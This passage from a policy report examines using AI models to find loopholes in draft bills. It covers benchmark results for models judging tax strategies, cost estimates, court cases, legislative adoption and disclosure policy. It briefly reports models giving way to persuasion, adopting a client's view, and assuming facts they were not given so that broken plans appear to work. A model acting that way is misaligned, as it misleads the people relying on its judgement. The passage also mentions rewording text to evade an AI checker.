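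Drafters should keep an arguable plan on the list even if they think the government would win. The government's chance of winning affects how urgently the bill needs repair.

### Models as judges

The easiest way to sort a long list of plans is to ask a second model whether each one works. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested this on their 36 known tax strategies and wrote a broken version of each, replacing one step so that the strategy could no longer meet its goal. The broken version of the foreigner's trust strategy, for example, gives the foreigner the power that the American needs to claim the loss.

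The researchers asked each model whether it was arguable ("viable" in the paper) that a strategy met its goals, and separately whether that claim was correct. The table shows how many of the 36 strategies each model accepted without seeing the experts' legal analysis.

| Model | Sound, arguable | Sound, correct | Broken, arguable | Broken, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 26 | 12 | 0 |
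| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 31 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 (baseline) | 36 | 26 | 31 | 11 |

An expert would have rejected every broken strategy under either question. The researchers kept rewriting the broken steps until none of the three stronger models called any of them correct, so the three zeros in the last column are not evidence of skill. Before the rewriting, the models had made the strategies work by assuming facts that nobody had given them. Even afterward, they accepted between 12 and 20 of the broken strategies as arguable.

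Asking the models only whether a plan is correct would remove more bad plans, but also some good ones. On that question, they rejected between 5 and 14 of the sound strategies. Some of those rejections may be right, since the IRS had challenged many of these strategies and some would fail in court, but a drafting team would still want to see the rejected strategies.

The models did worse at grading plans that other models had written. The rank correlation between their grades and the expert's was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude, where 1 means two judges put the plans in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Claude never gave the lowest grade and was more generous than the expert on half of the plans. Models are much better at grading when they can compare an answer with a known correct one, which a new bill doesn't have. When o1 graded answers to the missing-step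 test against the original steps, its correlation with a human expert was 0.89.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be stricter. But part of the problem is that models tend to agree with whatever the prompt presents. *DLawBench* (2026), a test based on legal consultations, found that models adopted the client's view of the case and built legal support for it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) had models decide 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, then showed them an argument for the other side. When the prompt included the model's first answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55 to 66 percent of trials, depending on how long it could reason. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 6 to 11 percent.

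When the judge gets both sides at once, its verdict can depend on which comes first. In the same study, swapping the order changed the verdict in 11 percent of trials for the steadiest model and 58 percent for the least steady. A team could have one model defend a plan and another attack it, run the judge in both orders, and give a lawyer any plan on which the verdict changes. Lawyers won't always agree either. Two law graduates, asked which of two arguments would be more likely to persuade a judge, chose the same one in 100 of 180 pairs, when guessing would have produced about 90 matches.

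### What false alarms cost

Suppose a search produces 100 candidate plans, of which 10 are real loopholes, and o3 accepts sound and broken plans at the same rates as it did for the known strategies. It would accept 35 of every 36 sound plans, so nearly all 10 real loopholes would pass. It would also accept 12 of every 36 broken plans, so 30 of the other 90 would pass too. About 40 plans would remain, and three out of four would be false alarms.

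The result depends on how many of the candidates are real.

| Real loopholes among 100 candidates | Plans that pass | Real share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 3% |
| 10 | 40 | 24% |
| 25 | 49 | 49% |

The last row matches the share of top grades in the strategy-writing test, where every prompt came from a known strategy. Results for a new bill would probably be closer to the first two rows, especially after many rounds of searching.

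A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. If Gemini also had to accept each plan, and its errors were independent of o3's, about 21 of the 100 plans would pass, including 9 of the 10 real ones. Models probably share some of their errors, so the team should expect more than 21 to pass.

Experts then have to read the remaining plans. Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed at least nine hours to reconstruct a known strategy from public sources. At nine hours per plan and $1,000 an hour, reading 40 plans would take 360 hours, or nine weeks for one lawyer, and cost $360,000, which is $36,000 for each real loophole. Reading all 100 without the model's screening would cost $900,000. A legislature's own lawyers cost less, and checking a finished plan may be quicker than reconstructing one.

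If a plan has a one-in-four chance of being real, a $9,000 review is worth paying for when the loophole would cost the government more than $36,000. A single owner who splits a company of 120 workers would cost the government $240,000.

### Ranking by money

Before estimating a plan's total cost, the team should ask whether anyone would carry it out. Splitting a company earns $2,000 per worker, so it isn't worthwhile if new contracts, payroll accounts and insurance cost more than that. Some plans also need other people to agree. Workers have to accept a change of employer when a company splits, and the straddle strategy works only if the other participants in the fund accept a taxable gain.

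The remaining plans can then be ranked by cost. The microsimulation of the example bill gives figures for two of them. For the other two, suppose there are 100 companies with 120 workers each, and 100 factories like the one whose staffing agency takes 11 workers onto its own payroll over New Year. The table assumes that four in ten of the companies that could use a plan do so.

| Plan | Users | Payment to each | Total | Increase over the $36 million baseline |
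|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss new workers in December and rehire them in January | 2,400 | $6,000 | $14.4 million | 40% |
| Split a company of 120 workers | 40 | $240,000 | $9.6 million | 27% |
| Dismiss workers to stay under 50 | 200 | $10,000 | $2 million | 6% |
| Lease workers from an agency | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2 million | 3% |

The first plan costs nothing until the second year, while the others cost money immediately. The order also depends on who discovers the plan. A single company with 10,000 workers could claim $20 million by splitting, more than all 2,400 small companies in the first row would collect together. The team should therefore record the largest amount a single user could take alongside the estimated total. In this bill, that figure would move splitting to the top of the list.

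### Would the courts stop it anyway?

Some legislators will object that courts already defeat most exploits, so testing a draft adds little. A recent case supports them. The 2017 US tax law taxed certain profits of a foreign subsidiary only if it had an American shareholder on the last day of the year. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in its Belgian subsidiary, sold the subsidiary to its British parent on December 28, 2018, and claimed a $2.4 billion deduction. The government didn't dispute on appeal that the plan complied mechanically with the tax code. The Tenth Circuit still refused the deduction in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), applying the economic substance doctrine, the American anti-avoidance rule. The company had conceded that the first three steps of the plan had no substantial purpose except saving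 tax.

Varian Medical Systems, a medical device maker, had more success with another gap in the same law. Congress created a deduction for dividends from foreign subsidiaries and excluded "dividends" that exist only in tax calculations, which the deduction would otherwise have covered. But the deduction applied to dividends paid after December 31, 2017, and the exclusion only to tax years that began after that date. Varian's tax year began on September 30, 2017, so for about nine months it could claim the deduction without the exclusion. In *Varian Medical Systems, Inc. and Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Judge Toro (2024) followed the plain text and held that a Treasury regulation couldn't override it. Davis Polk's *Chris Baratta discusses Varian Medical Systems v. Commissioner ruling with Bloomberg Tax* reports that more companies then took similar deductions.

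The court reduced Varian's foreign tax credits under another part of the new law, and in April 2026 it disallowed some of the deductions because Varian didn't directly own the subsidiaries concerned. Bloomberg Tax's *Varian Owes $7 Million After Tax Court Sunk Dividend Deductions* (2026) puts the final bill at $7.3 million. A team that had checked only the deduction clause would have overestimated what the gap was worth.

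Both cases lasted until more than eight years after the law's enactment. Treasury issued regulations against both plans in 2019, but in 2022 a court struck down the one Liberty Global had challenged because officials had skipped the required public comment period. The Tenth Circuit refused to rehear Liberty Global's case in August 2026. Drafters could have closed the Varian gap in 2017 by using the same date in both clauses. A solver could also have found the gap if somebody had coded the two dates and asked for a case where a paper dividend earns the deduction.

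The outcome can also depend on the judge. In a dissent quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem* (2026), Judge Eid agreed that Congress hadn't intended the gap but argued that courts shouldn't rescue Congress from it. The law firm Fenwick's commentary *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that the Tax Court first applies a separate test to decide whether the doctrine is relevant.

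Nobody knows what share of exploits courts defeat, because courts see only the plans that officials notice and the parties don't settle. The cases do suggest that drafters should first fix loopholes that rely on mismatched dates or on real changes to how a business operates. Plans made of paper steps, like Liberty Global's, are more likely to fail in court, so those repairs can wait if time is short. The economic substance doctrine covers only taxes, so if the example bill pays its $2,000 as a grant instead of a tax credit, the government can't use the doctrine against the three companies.

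## Fitting the test into a legislature's work

A ranked list of loopholes helps only if it reaches someone who can still change the bill. Legislatures now use AI at many points between the first draft and the vote, but mostly to write and summarize text and rarely to look for loopholes.

### What legislatures use AI for

Much of the AI in parliaments saves staff time on reading. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments so that staff can compare them quickly and spot attempts to stall a bill. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a system called Ulysses to classify legislative material. In New Zealand's drafting office, ordinary software parsed the documents and a model wrote only the summaries, according to Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain-language summaries of new laws*.

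The Congressional Research Service (CRS) tested six models over two years on summarizing about 1,000 bills, and less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Models might do less badly at finding loopholes, even though that seems harder, because a published summary has to be right in every sentence, whereas a loophole report can be useful if it points a lawyer to the right clause. The two years of testing probably also included models that are now out of date. Still, the result is a good reason to have a lawyer read a model's output before it goes to members.

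Italy's Chamber of Deputies is testing a rule-based engine called Houdini that checks drafts for clashes with existing law and for consequences the drafter may not have foreseen, according to Apolitical's *Italy's Chamber of Deputies testing generative AI to help draft legislation*. A search for clashes would miss many loopholes, though, such as splitting a company to collect the example bill's hiring credit.

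Rangone and Megale's *Risks Without Rights* (2025) distinguishes AI that only supports lawmaking from AI used in the core of lawmaking, because the two need different safeguards. On that view, a model that reports a loophole to a drafter probably counts as support, while a model that writes the fix is much closer to the core.

### House lawyers and AI-written drafts

In the US House, AI has added to the drafting lawyers' work. Congressional staff and outside groups write bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel then have to correct them. Owen Dahlkamp reported this in Politico in August 2026 after interviewing eight current and former officials with experience of the office, and *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarizes his report. An anonymous person who had advised the office on the technology told Politico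 that correcting the bills took longer than drafting them from scratch, but this is one person's impression, and nobody has published timings.

Small errors can be expensive. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, gave the example of choosing between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. In the example bill, a $2,000 credit would cut a company's tax by $2,000, while a $2,000 deduction would cut it by $420 at the 21 percent corporate rate. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) notes that congressional staff made mistakes with such choices long before chatbots existed.

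AI isn't the only reason for the heavy workload. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) reported that requests to the office rose by 72 percent, to 5,623, in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, and did not attribute the increase to AI. The office responded partly by hiring and partly by creating a "formatting only" track, which lays out a client's existing text without legal review. The track frees lawyers for other bills, but it lets an AI-written bill reach the House before any of them has considered what it means.

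Lobbyists could also skip the lawyers by handing AI-written amendments directly to a committee. In McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws*, Vermont state representative Monique Priestley says policy staff worry about this, although Priestley didn't know of a case.

A loophole test would depend on the same scarce lawyers, and sending them a hundred unsorted plans would only give them more AI text to correct.

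### The nearest attempts

Two researchers at George Mason University, Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick, tried ChatGPT and Grok on the FoRGED Act, Senator Roger Wicker's bill to overhaul defense purchasing. The models compared the bill with past reforms, predicted legal challenges, drafted notes and suggested improvements. The university's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* reports that an expert panel, which included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, found the summaries and comparisons helpful. The panel also found that the models couldn't always explain the gaps in their information, and worried that staff would come to prefer small adjustments to bold reforms because AI is good at refining existing text. The university reports no change to the bill, and nobody in the experiment played a contractor trying to get around it.

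Neil Chilson's critique of California's SB 1047 used imagined adversaries but no AI. Besides the ambitious prosecutor, Chilson imagined an official who wants to stop AI development altogether. An early version of the bill required developers to certify to a new agency, before training a model, that it was safe. The official could have claimed that training could not begin until the agency accepted the certificate, which would have let the agency block it. The later text only required developers to "transmit" a copy of their safety plan, which Out of Control acknowledges weakens the official's argument without ruling it out. Lawmakers had made this change and several others before Chilson published the two scenarios, so the scenarios did not prompt them. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

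Virginia's project is larger but less relevant to finding loopholes. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered state agencies to scan existing regulations and guidance with software from Vulcan Technologies, aiming to cut regulation by a third. The software searches for text that agencies could remove, and a shorter rule may be easier or harder to get around. Priestley's own use of AI in Vermont, which McQue also describes, is closer to a loophole test. She uploads draft bills to a language model, asks it to review particular provisions, and has another person check the proposals.

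### Estonia's missing word

Estonia has come closest to testing live bills with AI. In December 2025 its parliament, the Riigikogu, amended the gambling tax to raise it on all remote gambling. The text mentioned games of skill but left out games of chance, so online casinos would owe no tax for 2026. *From Slip-Up to Solution* puts the cost at about €2 million a month. Ministry lawyers, parliamentary staff, committee members and the president's office had all handled the bill.

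Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gave the old law and the amendment to Claude and Gemini and asked whether there were inconsistencies. Both found the gap immediately. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Ilves already knew that the text contained an error. A reviewer in December would have had to pick out the gap from the other issues the models flagged.

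Ilves then built a tool called Apsakaleidja, which runs every draft bill through a model and reports inconsistencies, missing references, vague wording and unintended consequences. Building it took only a few hours, because the Riigikogu publishes its drafts as open data. Officials told Ilves that they had since used it to correct errors in bills they were working on. Their account is the best evidence so far that an AI check has changed pending bills, but it is secondhand and doesn't include the names of the bills.

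The tool has three weaknesses for finding loopholes. It checks the draft without the existing law, and Ilves admits that some of its "high risk" warnings are very pedantic. It also looks for mistakes in the text rather than for plans a taxpayer could carry out.

No legislature, tax authority or drafting office appears to have published the results of an AI loophole test on a live bill. Some may have run one privately, since drafting offices work in confidence. Cary Coglianese, a law professor quoted by McQue, suggests comparing the errors that trained people and language models find in the same drafts. A drafting office could do that on a few current bills without changing its procedures.

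### When to test

| Moment | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before there is a text | Sponsors can still change the policy itself | The team can attack only the idea |
| First draft | Sponsors can repair the bill in private | Later edits make the results out of date |
| Committee | Members can vote on repairs | Sponsors have already defended the text in public |
| Final amendments | The team tests what will become law | The team has hours instead of weeks |

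Questioning a policy before drafting it used to be routine for American tax bills. TaxProf Blog describes how Ward Hussey, the main House tax drafter for much of the postwar period, asked staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before he wrote any statutory language. The House tax committee stopped working in this order in the mid-1990s, when it began to require a full text before markup. In the example bill, a company loses its whole credit when it hires a 50th employee. Questions like Hussey's would have exposed that cliff before drafting began.

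A legislature can't test every bill. House members introduced 10,564 bills in 2023 and 2024. At a dollar per attempt, running ten prompts on each would cost about $106,000. But if a lawyer spent 15 minutes on each answer, checking them would take more than 26,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 13 of the drafting office's 78 lawyers.

Most of those bills never reach a vote, so testing should probably start when a committee schedules a bill. CRS has the same problem with its summaries, and its director, Karen Donfried, told Congress that an AI tool could identify the bills heading to the floor so that analysts can summarize those first, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. For a scheduled bill, a full test of the first draft, a second one in committee and a short one on the final text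 would be reasonable. The later rounds take less work because the team can reuse its prompts, code and list of plans.

### Who runs it

The drafting lawyers know the text and the surrounding law best, and sponsors already trust them with secrets. But if they ran the test, they would be checking their own work. They are also short of time and increasingly short of experience. Stan reports that 58 percent of the House attorneys have served less than ten years.

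A nonpartisan office could run the test instead. The Congressional Budget Office already helps committees during markup and supplied cost estimates ahead of votes on the 2025 reconciliation act, so Congress is used to outside checks on a bill that is still changing. CRS also answers members in confidence, although Donfried doesn't yet trust AI models to produce analysis for them. Money is another obstacle. The Library of Congress, which houses CRS, asked for an extra $5.4 million in 2026 to build its own AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

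Each party is well suited to looking for loopholes in the other's bills because it has a strong motive to attack them, but that motive also makes it a poor judge. An opposition that finds a real loophole may save it for a speech instead of proposing a fix. Outsiders such as Ilves or the tax professors of 2017 are independent and cost the legislature nothing, but they can't start until the bill's text is public.

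The most sensible division of work is for the nonpartisan office to run the test and sort the results, and for the drafters to write the fixes. Opponents and outsiders could then submit further plans for the office to check the same way.

### Making it a duty

Some governments already require checks before a bill reaches parliament. Since 2018, Danish ministries have had to consider whether public bodies could administer a new law digitally, and a central office reviews their drafts. *Estonia Is Making AI Feasibility Assessment Mandatory in Its Legislative Process* (Lehtmets, 2026) describes a proposal to make policymakers assess, for every new law, whether automation or AI could be part of the solution. The Estonian government planned to apply it from May 1, 2026, so it has hardly any track record yet.

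These duties show that a government can add a technical check to ordinary drafting, but the required checks cover whether officials can administer a law, not whether people can get around it. The example bill would do well on the Danish check because a headcount on one date and a fixed payment are easy to automate, yet the winter rehiring plan exploits that same simplicity.

A duty on ministries also wouldn't cover bills that start elsewhere. Estonia's finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, pointed out that the gambling bill was not a government bill, according to ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*. The duty would have to apply in parliament, and there would need to be a consequence for skipping it. In Washington State, for example, tax breaks that lack a full purpose statement are presumed to expire.

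### Publishing and answering the results

Publishing the test results lets voters and opponents see whether sponsors dealt with a warning, but it also shows advisers where to look for loopholes. Confidential results avoid that risk but are easy to ignore. A compromise is to give the results to the sponsors first, then publish them with the committee report after the committee has fixed the loopholes it intends to fix. The published results should include the share of planted faults that the method found.

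Ilves has considered emailing committee chairs whenever the tool flags a serious problem, so that they would have "no excuse" for ignoring it. That would work only if someone first removed the pedantic warnings.

A specific person then has to be accountable for any errors. After the Estonian error, Ligi blamed legislators, and the parliament's chancellery dismissed a long-serving adviser, who planned to contest the dismissal in court, according to SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal* (2026). Many people had checked the bill, but the blame fell mostly on one employee. By contrast, European Parliament President Roberta Metsola told members in November 2026 that AI can help draft amendments but that they remain personally responsible for every legislative decision, according to Kitson's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI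 to draft laws* (2026).

Metsola's principle, applied to a loophole test, would require the bill's sponsor or the committee chair to answer each serious finding in writing. They could say that they have repaired the clause, that they accept the consequences, or that the plan to exploit it wouldn't work, with a reason. Staff can prepare these answers, but an elected member should sign them.

### A late amendment to a long bill

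A long bill that changes just before the vote is the hardest to test. In 2024 a House committee approved a 1,008-page defense bill. Burke reports that members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338, and the bill it passed had 1,484 pages. At two minutes a page, reading only the 476 extra pages would take about 16 hours.

Even a very short late amendment can create a loophole. Suppose the sponsors of the example bill have already added the repair that counts companies with the same majority owner as one. On the last day, a member who wants to help local shops adds the sentence *Each workplace counts as a separate company.* A retailer with 250 shops of 40 workers each that replaces ten workers a year in every shop could then claim $5 million without creating a job. The new sentence also contradicts the repair, and the bill doesn't settle which one prevails.

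A team that had tested the earlier text could probably catch this in an afternoon.

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| First half hour | Compare the new text with the last tested version and list every clause that uses a changed term |
| Next hour | Rerun the old plans and the honest companies, and update the code if only a number has changed |
| Next two hours | Have several models look for contradictions and for new plans that use the amendment |
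| Next two hours | Have a lawyer check the eight most expensive results |
| Last half hour | Send the sponsor the confirmed loopholes, their likely cost, and a list of what remains untested |

The check for contradictions should include existing law, as Ilves's first query did. The hour spent rerunning old plans after an amendment is the most valuable, because the team already knows what each plan earned before the change. If splitting a company becomes profitable again, the amendment has reopened a closed loophole.

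Six hours aren't enough to code a complicated new clause, find data for it, or research whether a court would block each plan. A small team also couldn't do this for 338 amendments, so it would have to start with the ones that affect the most money.

Sponsors who can't wait for a full test can delay the amendment's effective date. Estonia's parliament made its mistake in December and approved a correction by February 11. SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026) reports that around €4 million in revenue was at risk. If the new wording had applied only from July, the old tax would have stayed in force while parliament fixed the error.

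## Whether the tests help those who exploit the law

A language model prompt for finding lawful ways around a bill works as well for an adviser who sells such plans as for the bill's drafter. Blair-Stanek and colleagues acknowledge in the ethics statement of their tax study that the research could aid tax agencies or taxpayers. A legislature could end up worse off if the tools help advisers more than drafters.

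### The case that exploiters will win

The argument has four premises:

1. The tools that find loopholes for a legislature also find them for exploiters.
2. Exploiters adopt new tools faster, because a private firm can buy software without a committee's approval.
3. A bill is public for weeks or months before it binds anyone, while exploiters plan in private.
4. A legislature has to find every loophole, but an exploiter needs only one.

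If all four hold, cheaper tools make laws easier to exploit. Testing still wouldn't be a mistake, because advisers can buy the same models whether or not the legislature tests its bills. A legislature that refuses to test only gives up the benefit to itself. Testing helps exploiters only if it gives them something they couldn't easily get alone, such as a checked list of unrepaired loopholes.

Much of the argument comes from Bruce Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). Finding a loophole has always taken expertise, time, creativity and luck, and he expected AI to remove those limits. He thought governments that need years to close one loophole could not cope with hundreds. But he was more hopeful about new bills, because a legislator, a watchdog group or a reporter could run the text through the same tools before the vote. That wouldn't guarantee a fix, but it would bring the problem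 into the debate. Schneier expected a dangerous transition, because old laws would remain exposed, but thought the defenders would win in the end.

He expected ambiguity in the law to hold AI back for some time, because somebody would first have to turn the rules into code. That reassurance has held up poorly, because the language model that invented a new tax strategy worked from the ordinary text of the rules.

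The fourth premise is weaker than it sounds. If a bill has ten loopholes and a test has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one, the chance that at least one survives is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but the test finds nine on average. A surviving loophole in a hiring credit costs only what people claim through it, unlike a flaw in a computer network, which can give an intruder access to everything.

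The number of people searching is a bigger problem. A team that makes 30 attempts may well miss a flaw that a model spots only 3 percent of the time, but if a hundred advisers each make 30 attempts, one of them will almost certainly find it. The team could also make 3,000 attempts, but reading the answers at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours. The advisers split that reading among a hundred firms and bill their clients for it.

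### What a legislature can do about it

The legislature can search a draft for loopholes before its sponsors release it to outsiders, and nobody can profit from a loophole until the law takes effect. An adviser who finds one in a published bill has to keep quiet and hope that no professor, rival or opposition staffer reports it.

The legislature can also amend a law or delay its start. The government can sometimes respond quickly. When the 2017 tax law capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018 onward, people tried to pay their 2018 taxes early, and Schneier notes that the IRS ruled before the end of 2017 that most of them couldn't deduct the payments. Few loopholes can be closed by a ruling like that, and a law can last for decades, while the model that tested it will be out of date within months. Somebody would have to rerun the test on the enacted law, perhaps once a year, and the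 legislature would need a routine way to pass small corrections.

A broad purpose rule covers plans that nobody has thought of yet, including those that future models will find, but officials have to apply it case by case. If 2,400 small companies use the winter rehiring plan in the example bill, enforcing the rule at $1,000 a claim would cost the government $2.4 million and save it $14.4 million. However, a tribunal might have to hear 2,400 appeals, and the companies might keep claiming while they wait.

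Finally, governments can pay for better models. The German researchers whom Schneier quoted in November 2026 suggest that lawmakers use advanced AI to harden legislation. A government could outspend most advisers, and perhaps negotiate access to a model before its public release. But if the example bill were left unrepaired, a company with 10,000 workers could claim $20 million by splitting itself, so it has good reason to pay for a thorough search, while committee members earn nothing by doing the same.

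| Reply | Available now | Needs institutions to change |
|---|---|---|
| Act first | Sponsors can test a private draft | Someone must have the job of testing |
| Amend or delay | A later start date takes one line | Faster corrections after enactment |
| State a broad purpose | Drafters can add the rule to any bill | Courts must handle many more disputes |
| Buy better models | Commercial models are cheap | A budget, and permission to use them on confidential drafts |

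A legislature can write a broad rule and choose a later start date without changing how it works. But it would lose most of the advantage of moving first, because nobody would have the job of using that advantage.

### What has limited avoidance so far

In *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, Pollman (2019) asks why companies don't exploit more of the many gaps between laws. Pollman starts from five constraints on regulatory arbitrage that the law professor Victor Fleischer described in 2010. Regulatory arbitrage means structuring a deal to get better legal treatment while keeping its economic substance. For example, a company that would work best under Delaware law might incorporate in Bermuda to save tax. That makes sense only if the tax saving exceeds the extra costs, so a lawful plan may still not be worth using.

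The table applies Fleischer's constraints to an owner who splits 120 workers among three companies.

| Constraint | Effect on the plan | Does AI weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rules | A court may treat the three companies as one | Partly, by suggesting versions that fit the rules better |
| Transaction costs | The owner needs advice, contracts, three payrolls and the workers' consent | Yes for advice and paperwork, no for consent |
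| Professional reputation | A careful law firm may refuse to endorse the plan | Yes, if the owner no longer asks a firm |
| Ethics | The adviser or the owner may think it wrong | Partly, by removing the adviser |
| Politics | The owner may need officials' goodwill later | No |

Fleischer thought the professional and ethical constraints "almost trivial" in practice, so losing them may not change much. Fees matter more. A bakery would pay $9,000 for nine hours of a lawyer's time at $1,000 an hour, to get a rehiring plan that pays $6,000. Advisers already get around this by selling one plan to many clients, and 300 bakeries sharing the advice would pay $30 each.

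AI therefore changes little for plans that advisers can mass-produce. It matters more for plans that suit a single company, and for small business owners whom no adviser would bother to call, so a team estimating the cost of a loophole should assume that more companies will use it.

Secrecy has also limited how widely people exploit the law. Blair-Stanek and colleagues observe that advisers and taxpayers guard their plans closely, which protects the plans from the authorities but also keeps them from spreading. A model working from the text of the law can rediscover a plan without a leak. A tax authority can use a model the same way, so secrecy now protects a plan less.

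Pollman adds a different kind of constraint, public disapproval. Uber saved money by classifying its drivers as independent contractors, and for years its customers didn't mind. After a run of scandals in 2017, London's transport authority refused it a new license, partly because the company had used software called Greyball to evade regulators elsewhere. Uber won the license back in 2018 after accepting more oversight. New York then capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for drivers, which reduced what the company gained from the classification. Pollman stresses that this pressure works only when the public can see what a company is doing. It wouldn't restrain thousands of bakeries that each dismiss a baker in December, because those dismissals would never make the news.

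### Signs of use in 2025 and 2026

Tax advisers use AI, though mostly for routine work. Peck's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?* describes lawyers and accountants who increasingly rely on it for summaries, research and letters to clients. On June 24, 2026, the IRS issued its first guidance on the practice. Firms have to train staff, check accuracy, vet outside tools and keep client data in secure systems, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. These duties slow licensed advisers down, so the premise about faster adoption is only partly true of them. The duties don't apply to owners who consult a chatbot themselves.

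The plans such owners get from AI may not be clever. Farris (2026) complains in *AI is creating a new class of tax liability* that accountants now spend time talking clients out of false tax claims produced by AI. This is an opinion article in a trade magazine, but it is consistent with the high share of failed plans in the experiments.

Tax authorities are adopting the tools as well. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS as of June 2025, including choosing which returns to audit, according to Accounting Today's *What does the new AI-driven IRS mean for small accounting firms?* The agency has also lost roughly a quarter of its staff. Accounting Today's *The shift from annual tax planning to always-on strategy* urges accountants to search their clients' returns with AI before the IRS does. In Britain, HMRC expects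 to gain the power in 2027 to inspect the software and automated processes behind a company's tax figures, as Ingham (2026) reports in *HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations*. These inspections could show officials how a company arrived at a plan, which a tax return doesn't show.

There doesn't appear to be a publicly documented case from these two years of a company using a loophole that AI found. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because anyone who profits from such a loophole has a strong reason to keep quiet, and tax returns don't record who thought of the plan.

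### Who should see the results

Blair-Stanek and colleagues released all their code but only five of their 36 tax strategies. They said they withheld the other 31 because future models might see them in training, which would spoil them as a test, and because other researchers might use them to help taxpayers avoid tax. They shared all 36 with researchers at the IRS, and they offer the full set to others who want to fight tax avoidance and will sign an agreement on its use.

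The researchers withheld schemes that the IRS mostly knew about, but they published the new strategy that the model had invented, along with the full prompt, the model's answer and a legal discussion. This is odd, because the IRS may never have seen that strategy. But nobody could have checked the claim that it was new without reading it.

Because of this caution, an outsider without an agreement can run the code on only five strategies, too few to check the published scores or to learn whether newer models do better.

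A legislature faces the same choice with a list of loopholes in a bill.

| Policy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Outsiders can check the findings and press for repairs | Advisers get working plans, and some repairs may come too late |
| Publish after repair | Advisers learn only about closed loopholes | Sponsors can avoid publication by never making the repair |
| Share only with officials | Advisers get nothing | Voters can't tell whether anyone ignored a warning |

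Keeping a loophole secret only delays people who could run the same search. If a public model finds it in one attempt out of three, secrecy may gain the legislature a day. If lawyers needed several weeks to find it, secrecy may gain months, so it is easier to justify for loopholes that were hard to find.

Software companies also face the problem that publishing a flaw can help people exploit it. Security researchers often report a flaw to the company privately, then publish it after a deadline, commonly 90 days. For a bill, the natural deadline is the committee's report, but that doesn't settle what to print about loopholes the committee chose to leave open. The report could identify who would gain from a loophole and estimate its cost, but leave out the steps for using it. The IRS describes abusive schemes to the public in roughly this way, which makes them hard to copy. Members of all parties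 could read the steps in confidence before the final vote.

If a test finds a loophole that is left open, a company that uses it could argue in court that lawmakers knew about it and passed the bill anyway, so they must have accepted it. Sponsors who leave a loophole open for lack of time should state in writing that this was the reason and that they don't approve of its use.

### Loopholes that insiders put there

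Everything so far assumes that the people who write the bill want it to work. Schneier compares the wording that lobbyists slip into a tax bill to a back door that a programmer hides in software, and notes that the legislator who sponsors the bill may not know what the wording does. Even well-hidden wording is a carve-out if the sponsor knows its effect, but it is a loophole if only the lobbyist does.

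Schneier (2023), in *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, expected AI to produce "micro-legislation," tiny provisions that quietly benefit one person or group. At the time, he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders had not seen any lobbying firm use AI this way, according to The Washington Times (2023). Lobbyists already have opportunities to insert such provisions. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, cite research on American state legislatures showing that those with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. They also describe a Brazilian municipality that passed a bill in 2023 without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

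A lobbyist trying to hide a loophole in an amendment could run the text through a public testing tool and reword whatever it flags until it flags nothing. In Sadler and Sherburn's experiment, lawyers did something similar by hand. They altered statutes so that the changes looked unremarkable, and models from 2025 rarely detected them.

A legislature can make this harder by keeping some of its prompts and planted faults private and by changing models between rounds. It can also record who supplied each clause, which takes almost no work. Microsimulation is another check, and it doesn't depend on spotting suspicious words. Under the late amendment that treats each workplace as a separate company, one retailer with 250 shops collects $5 million. A simulation using company records would show that payment even if the amendment's wording looked harmless, provided the sample included the retailer.

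Legislators may also leave in a loophole that everybody knows about. According to Schneier's *Hacking the Tax Code*, often nobody closes or approves such a loophole, people get used to it, and after enough lobbying Congress or the IRS may make it legal retroactively. A test can't prevent this, but it can stop legislators from claiming that nobody knew, provided somebody outside the committee sees the results.

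### Flaws in laws already in force

Testing new bills would not have caught the flaw behind Australia's dual-citizenship crisis of 2017. Several members of Parliament were found to hold a second citizenship, which the constitution forbids. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the discovery led to by-elections, threatened the government's majority and cast doubt on decisions that ministers had already made.

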